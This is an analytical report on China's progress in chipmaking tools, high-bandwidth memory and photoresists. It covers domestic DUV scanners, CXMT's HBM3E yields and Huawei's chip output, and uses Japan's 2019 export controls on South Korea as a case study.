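Gigaphoton of Japan and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for DUV lasers. The leading Chinese maker, Beijing RSLaser, has a 193-nanometre prototype that suits 65- and 90-nanometre chips, well short of what an immersion scanner needs. According to a post on a Chinese financial site, SMEE's new immersion scanner nonetheless uses an RSLaser source. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that "building a light source is easy" but that keeping one stable at such high power is hard.

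It is uncertain how much the scanners depend on Japan. James writes that many critical components come from Japan and that late deliveries limited the 2026 plan to about five machines, but gives no source. In the earlier Tom's Hardware article, James said it was not known what Japanese equipment, if any, the machines contained. If the later account is right, Japan could stop production by extending its export controls.

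SMEE claims that over 90% of its key components are domestic, but that figure covers its chipmaking machines in general, including older and simpler types. A count of components also doesn't show whether the most difficult ones are domestic. A scanner with Chinese parts in ten of its twelve main groups would be 83% domestic, but if the other two were the lens and laser, it still couldn't print anything without foreign parts.

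### Etching, deposition, cleaning and metrology

An etcher turns gas into plasma inside a vacuum chamber and drives ions onto the wafer, where they cut away whatever the resist leaves exposed. Many deposition tools use a similar chamber to build up a film. Metrology tools measure the results and check for defects.

The table compares Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market (the localization rate) with their share of the world market. Most of the home figures come from China's semiconductor industry association, but the cleaning figure is an analysts' estimate in Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025). The world shares come from CSET.

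| Type of tool | Chinese share in China, 2025 | Chinese share worldwide, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning and resist removal | about 50% | 35% (dry resist removal only) |
| Etching | over 40% | 11% (dry etching) |
| Deposition | over 40% | 7% |
| Metrology | 25% | no figure |
| Lithography | 18% | 4% (only in i-line, an old type) |
| All tools | 35% | no figure |

The overall figure of 35% was up from 25% in 2024. Some articles describe it as a share of purchases and others as a share of the equipment in use. Purchases seem more likely, because fabs keep their tools for many years and the share in use could hardly rise ten points in a single year. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives a lower estimate of 23.2% for 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% by 2030.

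Even the 18% figure for lithography overstates China's progress, since most of it consists of tools for packaging and older chips. In 2025, state-affiliated buyers placed 421 orders for domestic lithography machines and parts, worth a total of about 850 million yuan (roughly $120 million). That would buy about one and a third ASML immersion scanners.

Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, earned 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.1 billion in all of 2020. It is now the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company, ahead of KLA, the American metrology specialist. Its growth has slowed a little, and Li (2026) reports in *China chip equipment maker Naura posts 25% revenue growth* that research spending and thinner margins squeezed its profit. AMEC, best known for its etchers, increased both revenue and profit by more than 30% in 2025. SiCarrier showed about 30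 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, but no scanner, and reportedly had orders worth more than 10 billion yuan later that year.

Much of this success is still in older generations of chips. Naura supplies more than 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, according to Bits&Chips' *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*. Naura's etchers had reached 14-nanometre production by the end of 2025, when SMIC was starting to test them on a 7-nanometre line. In atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time and matters most for advanced chips, Chinese firms had under 1% of the world market in 2024. An AMEC etcher for 5-nanometre chips has entered validation at TSMC. This is the best evidence of quality, because TSMC can buy the best American and Japanese etchers and has no patriotic reason to favour Chinese suppliers.

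Government pressure accounts for some of the demand. Officials have told chipmakers that at least half the equipment in any new capacity must be Chinese, although the rule is unpublished and looser for advanced lines. The rule applies to total equipment spending, so it probably doesn't guarantee customers for the new Chinese scanners, although James thinks it does. If scanners are a quarter of a fab's tool budget, the fab can buy them all from ASML and still comply by buying two thirds of everything else from Chinese firms.

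### Why scanners are harder

CSET attributes the slow progress in lithography to complexity. One bad subsystem can ruin a scanner's overlay, because independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the lens, the mask stage, the wafer stage, the alignment sensor and heat each add an error of 1.1 nanometres, the total is 2.5 nanometres. If the lens adds 5 nanometres instead, the total is 5.5, and perfecting the other four would only reduce it to 5. An etcher has fewer subsystems that need such precision, and its operators can compensate for many flaws by adjusting the gas, pressure or power.

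Etchers are also easier to try out than scanners. A fab with twenty etchers can replace one with a Chinese model, run a few wafers through it and compare the results with the other nineteen. Scanners are harder to mix because every lens distorts the pattern slightly differently, and layers printed on different makers' machines don't line up well.

As a result, Chinese etching firms have had far more practice than Chinese scanner makers. AMEC had more than 8,800 process chambers on over 220 production lines by June 2026, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). Even if Yuliangsheng reaches its 2026 target, Chinese fabs will have only about 15 domestic immersion scanners.

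A toolmaker can improve an etcher one part at a time. When US restrictions in 2023 stopped the American company Lam Research from servicing some of its machines in China, Naura developed replacements for their worn electrostatic chucks, which hold the wafer in place. A new part is easy to judge when the rest of the machine works. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* describes fabs making similar upgrades to the wafer stages, optical elements and sensors of their scanners. The parts come through secondary channels, so many are probably foreign, but Chinese suppliers could test their own parts the same way, without having to get everything right at once, as the maker of a complete new scanner must.

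Access to foreign machines explains less of the difference. Chinese engineers have been able to study scanners as well as etchers, since China imported about 180 DUV lithography machines between 2021 and 2024. Taking a lens apart shows its shape but not how to polish one. China acquired the know-how for dry resist removal in 2016, when a Beijing state investor bought the US company Mattson Technology, which now leads the world in these tools, but China can't buy Zeiss or Cymer in the same way.

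Chinese fabs' willingness to test domestic tools matters more. A former Naura employee told Reuters that SMIC and others preferred American equipment and hardly gave Chinese firms a chance until the 2023 restrictions left them no choice. Some Chinese fabs still have a choice of scanners, because ASML can sell them certain older immersion models under a Dutch licence. The memory makers CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion. Lin Qingyuan argues that tighter restrictions could remove that choice and so speed up Chinese toolmaking. This is plausible for reliability and overlay, which improve with use, but more demand from fabs won't make up for the lack of a lens supplier.

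### SMIC's N+3 process

China makes its most advanced chips with foreign scanners and a great deal of multipatterning. TechInsights took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and found that SMIC had made it with N+3, the successor to its 7-nanometre process, using only DUV lithography. The chip is of production quality, but *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (TechInsights, 2026) concludes that N+3 won't be viable for data-centre chips, because they are much larger and too few of them would work.

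A simple formula shows why size matters so much. If defects fall at random, the share of chips without any is

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the chip. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has put D for SMIC's 7-nanometre process at about 0.14, twice the figure for comparable TSMC processes.

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip (1 cm²) | Large AI chip (8 cm²) |
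|---|---|---|
| 0.07 (TSMC) | 93% | 57% |
| 0.14 (SMIC, 7-nanometre) | 87% | 33% |
| 0.50 (hypothetical new process) | 61% | 2% |

No defect figure for N+3 is public, and the last row only illustrates that a new process can be good enough for phone chips but unusable for large AI chips. Real AI chips have better yields than the row suggests, because chipmakers can switch off the damaged sections of some faulty chips or design several smaller chips to work together.

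The extra steps of multipatterning cause some of these defects and require more deposition, etching, cleaning and scanner time. TrendForce says the cost and yield of DUV multipatterning become increasingly hard to sustain below 7 nanometres. A domestic immersion scanner wouldn't change this, because at best it would match the ASML machines SMIC already uses. But it would let SMIC add production lines without a foreign government's permission.

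### When a Chinese scanner could replace ASML's

Korean experts expect yield and throughput tests to take two to three years, according to ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026). They guess that initial yields will be 10% to 20%, but profitable production requires 90%. The investment bank UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines in two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. That would be between 2028 and 2031.

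AI Futures Project uses a harder test, large-scale commercial production of 7-nanometre chips with domestic scanners, and estimates that China will meet it between 2032 and 2038. The later date comes from taking the date of SMEE's first machine comparable to ASML's first DUV machine and adding 27 years, the time between that ASML machine and TSMC's 7-nanometre production. This method isn't very convincing, because for most of those 27 years nobody was trying to make 7-nanometre chips.

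The group's other method is better. It treats Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as equal to an ASML machine from 2007. ASML took eight more years to produce a scanner capable of 7-nanometre work, and TSMC took another three to start production. At the same pace, China would have such a scanner in 2033 and start production in 2036. SMIC should need less than three years for the last step, because it already runs a 7-nanometre process on ASML's scanners.

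Chinese industry leaders, including executives of Naura and YMTC, have proposed goals for the five-year plan that runs to 2030. They aim for stable production of 14-nanometre chips but only trial operation of an all-Chinese 7-nanometre line. Although they have every reason to promise more, they do not promise volume production at 7 nanometres this decade. Chinese scanners will probably be in routine use for 28-nanometre chips around 2029 and for 7-nanometre chips between 2031 and 2035. Both estimates depend on a Chinese firm learning to make the lenses, which none has yet publicly shown it can do.

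## High-bandwidth memory: how yield limits China's CXMT

Chinese fabs can keep making AI processors on the foreign scanners they already own, but each advanced processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its successive generations are HBM2, HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4. In December 2024 the United States announced export controls on HBM2E and everything newer (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026, *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*). Epoch AI, a research group, considers HBM the tightest limit on how many AI chips Huawei can make in 2026.

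China's main hope of replacing the foreign supply is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. CXMT can now make HBM3E, but most of the HBM3E it makes probably doesn't work.

### From memory die to finished stack

An HBM3E stack has eight or twelve memory dies (pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) on top of a base die that connects them to the processor. The stack sends data over 1,024 lines at once, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits a second. That comes to about 1.2 terabytes a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*.

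The fab first makes the memory dies much as it would for ordinary DRAM. It then etches deep, narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, which will carry signals and power between the layers. CXMT's design has 3,000 vias per layer, or 24,000 in an eight-layer stack, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (2026).

The wafer is still too thick for the vias to reach the other side. Workers glue it to a stiff carrier and grind it down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than most human hairs, to expose the copper inside the vias. They test the dies, cut up the wafer and stack the dies that pass, joining the layers with tiny solder bumps. Some manufacturers melt all the solder at once and then fill the gaps with resin, while others press each die onto a film under heat. Analysts disagree about which method CXMT uses.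 The last step is to test the whole stack.

Epoch AI has listed which tools China can still import for a related process that joins copper directly to copper without solder. HBM needs most of the same steps:

| Step | Leading toolmakers | Do export controls restrict the tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching the holes | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's yes, Tokyo Electron's no |
| Lining and filling the holes | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
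| Thinning the wafer | Disco, Accretech | To a limited extent |
| Gluing it to a carrier | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Cutting out the dies | Disco, Panasonic | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The restrictions therefore fall mainly on the front end, the work a fab does on whole wafers, and much less on the back end, which covers stacking and packaging. Chinese packaging firms also have decades of experience assembling chips for foreign customers, and CXMT has worked with one of them, Tongfu Microelectronics, for some time.

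### Why stacking punishes poor yield

One failed layer usually ruins a whole stack, including all the good dies in it. If each bonding step succeeds with probability b, and failures are independent, the share of n-layer stacks that survive is

stack yield = bⁿ

| Success rate of each bond | Eight layers | Twelve layers |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

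A success rate of 95% sounds respectable, but it wastes a third of all eight-layer stacks and nearly half of all twelve-layer ones.

Bad dies that pass testing lower the yield further. If a share g of the stacked dies work, the yield falls to (g × b)ⁿ. With b at 98%, if 2% of the stacked dies are bad, the yield falls from 85% to 72% for eight layers and from 78% to 62% for twelve.

Without any testing, HBM would be hopeless at CXMT's yields. If 30% of the dies on a wafer work and the maker stacks them blindly, about one eight-layer stack in 15,000 will have eight good dies. Testing first means the front-end loss counts only once:

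overall yield = front-end yield × back-end yield

HardverFokusz.hu gives a die yield of 30% and a stacking yield of 70% for CXMT's HBM3E. At those yields, 240 of every 800 dies pass the test, which is enough for 30 eight-layer stacks, and 21 of those stacks work. The working stacks contain 168 of the original 800 dies, or 21%. Wang and colleagues at SemiAnalysis assume yields of 35% and 70% for CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, so about 25% of dies would end up in working stacks.

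If all back-end losses happen during bonding, a back-end yield of 70% over eight layers means that each layer bonds successfully 95.6% of the time. At the same rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would drop from 21% to 18%.

Wang and colleagues' figures suggest that low front-end yield limits CXMT more than stacking does, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Perfect stacking would raise the overall yield from 25% to 35%. Raising front-end yield to the 85–90% they consider normal for mature DRAM of this generation would bring the overall yield to about 61%, even with no improvement in stacking.

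The front-end yield is so low partly because HBM dies are larger than ordinary ones, but size can't explain all of it. If 70% of CXMT's ordinary dies worked and an HBM die were twice as large, 49% of HBM dies should still work (0.7²). Many of the other failed dies probably store data correctly but are too slow or lose their charge too quickly for HBM.

### CXMT's path to HBM3E

CXMT started in 2016 as a joint project of Zhu Yiming, a chip entrepreneur, and the city government of Hefei. It based its first products on designs from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009, and in 2019 licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents. It made its first annual profit in 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue, twice its share a year earlier.

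CXMT's progress in HBM has been less steady. It began with HBM2 and then made samples of HBM3, but in June 2026 Wang and colleagues wrote that it was still struggling to stabilise supply of eight-layer HBM3. They thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip that generation, since customers wanted something more competitive for 2027.

CXMT began risk production of HBM3E, a trial run before customers have approved the product, in August 2026. By September, two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the memory. On 28 October, Reuters reported that CXMT would begin limited production within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its output was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, adds that CXMT had sent customers two versions, a standard design and an update meant to improve yields.

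CXMT seems to have met that date. Morgan Stanley says production began in November, ahead of the 2027 start that Tom's Hardware had thought possible in September. The delay has been in the back end, where CXMT is building a 17.1 billion yuan (about $2.4 billion) plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM. Its completion has slipped from mid-2026 to the end of the year, according to *長鑫HBM傳量產 良率4成優於預期* (林, 2026).

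Estimates of CXMT's current yield differ. Morgan Stanley puts it at about 40% and says CXMT is aiming for 50% to 70% by the second quarter of 2027. Two days earlier, the Japanese broker Nomura had estimated about 25% after final testing. The two firms may be measuring yield at different stages. If 40% is the share of dies that pass before stacking, a back-end yield of 70% would bring the overall yield down to 28%, close to Nomura's figure and within the range that Reuters reported.

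Yield also depends on how strict the test is. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. A company that accepts slower memory can pass more of its dies, so CXMT's yield of 25% or 40% may not be comparable with SK Hynix's yield of 70%.

Even so, these figures are not bad for a new product. *国产HBM3e内存终于量产了* (快科技, 2026) puts CXMT about two years behind Samsung and SK Hynix, which reportedly had HBM3E yields of only 10% to 20% when they began mass production in 2024. Neither Korean company publishes its yields, as *中 메모리 추격 빨라졌다…CXMT, 예상 깨고 HBM3E 수율 40%* (장, 2026) points out, so the comparison rests on press reports. If those reports are roughly right, the Korean companies took about two years to get from there to 70%. Morgan Stanley's upper target implies that CXMT will do the same by mid-2027, which it could hardly manage unless it has already solved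 most of the front-end problems.

The Korean firms have meanwhile moved to newer generations of HBM. Samsung began shipping HBM4 in February 2026, and the yield of its next version, HBM4E, has passed 70% in reliability testing, according to 许's *三星HBM4E良率突破70%，第七代AI内存开发进入稳定阶段*. The industry usually considers a process mature at 80%.

### What the shortage does to Huawei's output

Epoch AI's 2026 model works from memory wafers to finished AI chips, and so estimates how much computing power Huawei could produce if it used only Chinese HBM. The main inputs are:

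- **Wafers.** CXMT's HBM capacity grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. These are SemiAnalysis's estimates.
- **Huawei's share.** Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, 70% in 2027 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese designers compete for it. It also gets everything from XMC, a smaller maker with a tenth of CXMT's output.
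- **Time lag.** A wafer takes five months to become part of a finished AI chip.
- **Nvidia's share.** Nvidia uses 52% of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44% in the next two years.

If CXMT's capacity rises steadily and each wafer needs five months, only wafers started by the end of July can become chips in 2026. That leaves roughly 110,000 wafers at most, including some started in late 2025, compared with 360,000 if CXMT ran at 30,000 a month all year. Epoch AI says its timing assumptions cut Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM to a quarter.

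The next table shows Nvidia's lead over a Huawei that relies on Chinese HBM alone.

| Nvidia's lead | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The third row is the product of the first two. China's memory supply improves greatly in this forecast, but Huawei's total output catches up much less with Nvidia's because Nvidia's processors improve faster. Nvidia's lead in total memory bandwidth, which matters more for some AI work, shrinks from 71 times to 32.

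Huawei can make far more AI chips than Chinese HBM alone would allow. Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026. Of these, 240,000 use Chinese HBM, 510,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled, and 750,000 use no HBM. Counting all these chips, Nvidia's lead in 2026 is about 25-fold rather than 200-fold.

Smuggling is the least certain part of China's HBM supply. Wang and colleagues describe HBM reaching China through companies in third countries, sometimes inside partly assembled modules that the buyer later takes apart to remove it. Epoch AI infers the volume from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and treats the result as speculative. It tested an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. That would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output from about 1% of Nvidia's to 11%.

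The fall from 73 times to 11 depends on CXMT raising its yields and moving a fifth of its wafers into HBM by the end of 2028, up from 2% at the end of 2025, neither of which is certain. Doubling yield raises output as much as doubling wafers, so such a forecast depends a good deal on whether Morgan Stanley or Nomura is right about the current yield.

### Ordinary memory as a substitute

The 750,000 chips without HBM are Huawei's Ascend 950PR. Epoch AI thinks they probably use memory close to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. This memory sits in separate modules and doesn't have to be stacked beside the processor.

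The disadvantage is slower memory. The 950PR reads 1.6 terabytes a second from memory, half as much as Huawei's previous chip. The 950DT, which uses the same processor dies but has HBM, reads 4 terabytes a second.

How much slow memory matters depends on the task. When a language model takes in a question, it processes all the words together and does a lot of calculation for each byte it reads from memory, so slow memory does little harm. When it writes the answer, it produces one small piece of text at a time and has to read much of the model again for each piece. If a model needs to read 100 gigabytes at each step, the 950PR would take 62 milliseconds to read them and the 950DT would take 25, however fast their processors were. Huawei therefore aims the 950PR at taking in questions and saves its HBM for writing answers.

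This is a real substitute in part of the market. Even Nvidia, which can buy every generation of HBM, sells a chip with the same memory bandwidth as the 950PR. But Huawei's published plans up to 2029 show no sign of using ordinary memory more widely, presumably because chips that can't generate answers quickly are worth less. New ways of designing or running models might reduce the need for bandwidth, but they would help Nvidia too.

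### Why a state accepts yields that a company would not

CXMT has little commercial reason to make HBM. Ordinary DRAM has become so scarce that CXMT's operating margin reached about 70% in early 2026, with almost no contribution from HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT gets more than three times as many usable bits from a wafer of ordinary DRAM as from a wafer of HBM. The company's plan to raise 29.5 billion yuan from a share listing doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues forecast that CXMT will devote many more wafers to HBM, but they assume that the government will pressure it to do so.

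A government that wants AI chips may accept expensive HBM, because the chips can't be sold without it. A 950DT with 96 gigabytes of HBM might sell for about $20,000. At $15 a gigabyte, Epoch AI's deliberately low estimate of the price of smuggled HBM, its memory costs $1,440. If poor yields made Chinese HBM three times as expensive, the chip would cost about $2,900 more to make, or 14% of its price. Buyers would probably pay that, since Huawei and three other Chinese designers raised their prices by 20% to 50% in September 2026.

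The larger cost is the sales CXMT loses by making less ordinary memory. Its 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 will be nearly 9% of its capacity. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's revenue to exceed $50 billion in 2026, so losing 9% of it would cost more than $4 billion a year, minus the revenue from HBM.

Hefei's investment funds put up 80% of the money for CXMT's first phase and kept their stake as losses mounted. Even after CXMT made a profit in 2025, its accumulated losses stood at 36.65 billion yuan (about $5 billion). Producing at a loss gives engineers the practice they need to raise yields.

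However, subsidies can't make up for low yield indefinitely, because CXMT's wafer capacity is limited. At an overall yield of 25%, it needs 2.8 times as many wafers as it would at 70% to make the same amount of HBM, and new fabs take years to build.

Morgan Stanley expects China's HBM3E output in 2027 to be enough for about 800,000 AI chips, less than a fifth of the number China will ship. Given SemiAnalysis's wafer forecasts and Epoch AI's five-month lag, the wafers available for finished chips would nearly double in 2028. If yield also rose from 45% to 65%, output would be 2.7 times the 2027 level, or about half of what China needs in 2027. At that pace, CXMT would cover the 2027 need in 2029 or 2030. Demand will have grown by then, so 2030 or slightly later seems a reasonable guess for when China could manage without foreign HBM, but only if its chip designers accept memory two or more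 generations old.

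## Photoresists and high-purity chemicals: what Japan's 2019 restrictions on South Korea showed

A fab can keep using a lithography scanner for years after the maker stops selling them, but it uses up chemicals every day, and Japanese companies make most of the best ones. In July 2019 Japan tightened controls on sales of three of these chemicals to South Korea, home of the world's two largest memory makers. Within months South Korea was managing with very little Japanese hydrogen fluoride. It also quickly found another source of EUV photoresist, but that source was a joint venture of a Japanese company, and seven years later Korean resist makers are still behind Japan's.

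### Why the formula is not enough

A photoresist holds the scanner's pattern until the fab etches it into the layer below. Once dry, a resist for advanced chips is mostly resin, which the developing liquid can't dissolve at first. The resin contains a little photoacid generator, a compound that releases acid where light hits it. When the fab bakes the wafer, each acid molecule moves through the resin and strips off protective groups one after another, so the exposed parts will dissolve. A weak base, called a quencher, neutralises stray acid at the edges of the pattern. A solvent keeps the mixture thin enough to spread over a spinning wafer.

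Chipmakers name each resist after the light it responds to. The oldest are g-line and i-line, followed by KrF (248 nanometres), ArF (193 nanometres, the light that immersion scanners use) and EUV.

A good resist prints fine detail, needs little light and leaves smooth edges, but improving one of these usually harms another. If the acid travels further, for example, the resist needs less light but the edges blur. Suppliers and fabs work out the compromise together. According to 虎嗅网's *日本，不敢断供光刻胶* (2026), logic chips, working memory and flash memory all need different ArF recipes, and so can different layers of the same chip. Japanese firms have thousands of recipes that have worked in production. A 7-nanometre process can need ArF immersion resist for more than 35 layers, according to 金融界's *方正证券：光刻材料全链条国产提速 高端品进入规模化交付新阶段* (2026). A newcomer therefore has to match a whole family of products.

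Each batch must also behave like the last. Resin consists of long chains, and a batch with slightly shorter chains dissolves faster. If a 1% change in a resist's sensitivity changes line width by 1%, a batch that is 5% too sensitive would make every 20-nanometre line one nanometre too thin.

Hydrogen fluoride isolates the problem of purity because it is a simple, well-known compound. Fabs use it to etch and clean wafers. A litre of cleaning liquid with one part per billion of copper contains about 9.5 × 10¹⁵ copper atoms. If they all stuck to one wafer, there would be one copper atom for every 50 silicon atoms on its surface. At one part per trillion, or a gram in a million tonnes, there would be one for every 50,000. In practice very few of the atoms stick, but even a very small number can spoil a transistor.

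Reaching that level of purity depends mostly on plumbing and measurement. Pipes, valves, filters and drums all shed traces of metal into the liquid, so a producer needs materials that don't and instruments sensitive enough to check. A chemist who knows the formula can still be years away from making a product that a fab would buy.

### Getting a new resist into a factory

A fab considering a new resist first checks samples for metals and particles, then prints test patterns and measures the lines. If the results are good, it runs some wafers through the whole process with the new resist and compares the finished chips with those made using its usual supplier's resist. Each wafer can take up to six months to process, so two such trials in a row can take a year. The fab will also want to see that several batches give the same result.

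Fabs have little to gain from switching resists in normal times. Chipmakers worldwide spent only about $3.3 billion on semiconductor resists in 2025, so a cheaper resist saves a fab very little. A bad one can ruin wafers worth far more than the resist.

Passing the tests doesn't guarantee orders either. Nata Opto-electronic, one of China's leading resist makers, built a production line for 25 tonnes of ArF resist a year and later expanded it to 50. Its resist passed a customer's qualification in December 2020, but Tom's Hardware reports that Nata had sold little of it by the time the project formally ended in 2024. Nata's revenue from ArF resist that year was just over 10 million yuan ($1.44 million), according to Ma (2026) in *External challenges catalyzing semiconductor supply chain self-sufficiency*.

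### What Japan did in July 2019

On 1 July 2019 Japan announced new rules for exports of hydrogen fluoride, photoresist and fluorinated polyimide, a heat-resistant plastic used in chips and displays. From 4 July, Japanese exporters had to apply for an individual licence each time they shipped these materials to South Korea, instead of using bulk licences that covered many shipments. The rule also covered related technology, according to Baker McKenzie's *Additional restrictions added to METI's licensing policies and procedures*. Japan said South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly. The press mostly saw the measure as retaliation for a South Korean court ruling that ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers.

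The controls were a useful natural experiment because they were unexpected and applied to only three products and one country. Makioka and Zhang (2024), in *The Impact of Export Controls on International Trade*, compared Japan's exports of the three products to South Korea with its exports of similar chemicals and its exports to other countries. They then repeated the calculation 1,000 times with products or countries that the policy didn't affect, to see how often a change of the same size would appear by chance.

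The experiment is seriously limited because customs categories are much broader than the products Japan restricted. The photoresist controls covered mainly EUV resist, which made up less than 1% of its customs category by weight.

### Hydrogen fluoride

In 2018, South Korea got 32% of its hydrogen fluoride imports, by value, from Japan and 63% from China. In the first three months of the controls, Japan's hydrogen fluoride exports to South Korea fell to 3% of what Makioka and Zhang would otherwise have expected, and they were still well below normal in 2021. Monthly figures in Asia Business Daily's *No Major Damage Reported... Ultimately, Both Countries Lose the Game* show a similar drop, from $5.29 million in June 2019 to $680,000 a year later.

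The newspaper credits Korean producers such as Soulbrain and Ram Technology, which had begun making the chemical in Korea by then. Makioka and Zhang also found that Korean firms increased domestic production after the controls. Korean subsidiaries of Japanese firms did too, but their output doesn't count as replication, just as a TSMC factory in America doesn't.

Trade data suggest that Korean producers replaced less of the Japanese hydrogen fluoride than the headlines imply. South Korea's total imports of the chemical hardly changed, because imports from the United States, Taiwan and China rose. If Korean producers had replaced the Japanese product themselves, the total should have fallen by about a third.

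Korean chipmakers may have bought finished hydrogen fluoride from other countries, which would be rerouting. Or Korean chemical firms may have imported more of the raw product and purified it themselves, which would replicate the difficult step but create a new dependence on whoever supplies the raw material. Customs records don't show purity, so they can't show which happened. Some of the hydrogen fluoride Korea imported from the United States may have been Japanese, since Japan's exports to the United States also rose.

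### Photoresist and polyimide

Japan had a much stronger position in photoresist, supplying 88% of South Korea's imports in 2018. Yet its overall resist exports to South Korea hardly changed. Korean buyers stocked up in July 2019, bought a little less for a few months, and then returned to normal. In December, Japan resumed three-year bulk licences for some resist sales.

The value of South Korea's imports of Belgian resist rose more than tenfold in the first quarter of the controls, mostly because the average price per kilogram rose. Belgian resist had cost $5.50 a kilogram on average before the dispute, while EUV resist costs $3,500 to $4,400, so South Korea had evidently started buying a different product. According to press reports, Samsung was getting EUV resist from RMQC, a joint venture between the Japanese resist maker JSR and Belgium's imec.

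A year's supply of the resist that mattered most could fit in one lorry. South Korea spent $3.9 million on Belgian resist in 2018. A tenfold rise would add about $35 million a year, which buys roughly nine tonnes at $4,000 a kilogram. By comparison, Japan sold South Korea about 2,650 tonnes of resist of all types in 2018.

Samsung's purchases from Belgium solved its immediate problem but didn't replicate the technology. The resist still relied on JSR's knowledge, and Japan might have been able to stop the arrangement. Korean firms have since made real progress, and Dongjin Semichem now sells resist to Samsung. According to 虎嗅网, South Korea has a fairly complete supply of ArF resists but is still one or two generations behind Japan in EUV resists, seven years after the restrictions and with Samsung's EUV machines available for testing.

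Makioka and Zhang found no visible change for fluorinated polyimide. Japan supplied 21% of imports in the category that includes it, behind the United States and China, and restricted only part of that category.

| Material | Japan's share of Korean imports, 2018 | Purchases from elsewhere | Production by Korean firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen fluoride | 32% | United States and Taiwan, within months | Within a year, for at least part of demand |
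| EUV photoresist | 88% (all resists) | Belgium, within months | Still one or two generations behind in 2026 |
| Fluorinated polyimide | 21% | No visible change | No visible effect on imports |

### Did the controls hurt South Korea?

Makioka and Zhang estimate that South Korea's imports of chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands fell by 98.6% in the third quarter of 2019, and those from Germany by 97.4%. They suggest that chipmakers may have put off buying machines because they weren't sure of getting the chemicals to run them. This seems unlikely to explain most of the fall. Demand for memory chips was weak in the second half of 2019, which is reason enough to delay a purchase, and lithography machines are so expensive that a few deliveries can greatly change a quarter's figures. South Korea's chip exports also dipped at the end of the year, but Makioka and Zhang call that evidence inconclusive.

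Japan required licences for the exports rather than banning them, and it did grant licences. South Korea's experience is therefore better evidence of how customers respond to the threat of losing a supplier than of how they would cope if supplies stopped. TrendForce's *Japan Rumored to Curb Photoresist Exports as China Targets 40% Self-Sufficiency* (2025) reports that advanced resists keep for only three to six months, so customers would have little time to adapt to a cutoff.

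### China's resists in 2025 and 2026

China has the same dependence on Japan that South Korea had, but starts from a weaker position. Estimates of China's self-sufficiency in photoresist vary widely. The broker's note in 金融界 takes its figures from China's electronic materials association. TrendForce's *China Pushes Advanced Photoresist as Xuzhou B&C Targets KrF and ArF* (2026) relies on Chinese and Hong Kong media, and 愛傳媒's *大陸不是南韓 日本突襲禁運高階光刻膠無法造成「珍珠港事件」* (2026) is a Taiwanese opinion piece.

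| Type of resist | Lowest estimate of China's domestic share | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| g-line and i-line | 20–25% (金融界) | over 60% (愛傳媒) |
| KrF | under 1% (TrendForce) | over 15% (虎嗅网) |
| ArF | under 1% (TrendForce) | under 1% (金融界) |
| EUV | still in research (TrendForce) | still in research |

The g-line and i-line figures differ partly because of wafer size. The 60% covers all wafers, including the small ones used for simple chips, while 愛傳媒 gives 20–25% for the more demanding resists used on 300-millimetre wafers. The KrF estimates are harder to reconcile. The materials association, which has less reason to exaggerate than companies trying to sell shares, puts the figure at 3%.

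Nata's sales support the ArF figure. China's market for semiconductor resist was worth about 5.6 billion yuan in 2024. If ArF resist was 40% of that, Nata's sales of 10 million yuan were 0.4% of the ArF market. Nata could also make much more than it sells. South Korea paid an average of $150 a kilogram for Japanese resist in 2018. At that price, Nata's sales would come to less than ten tonnes, a fifth of what its line can make. ArF resist costs more than the average, so the real amount was probably smaller.

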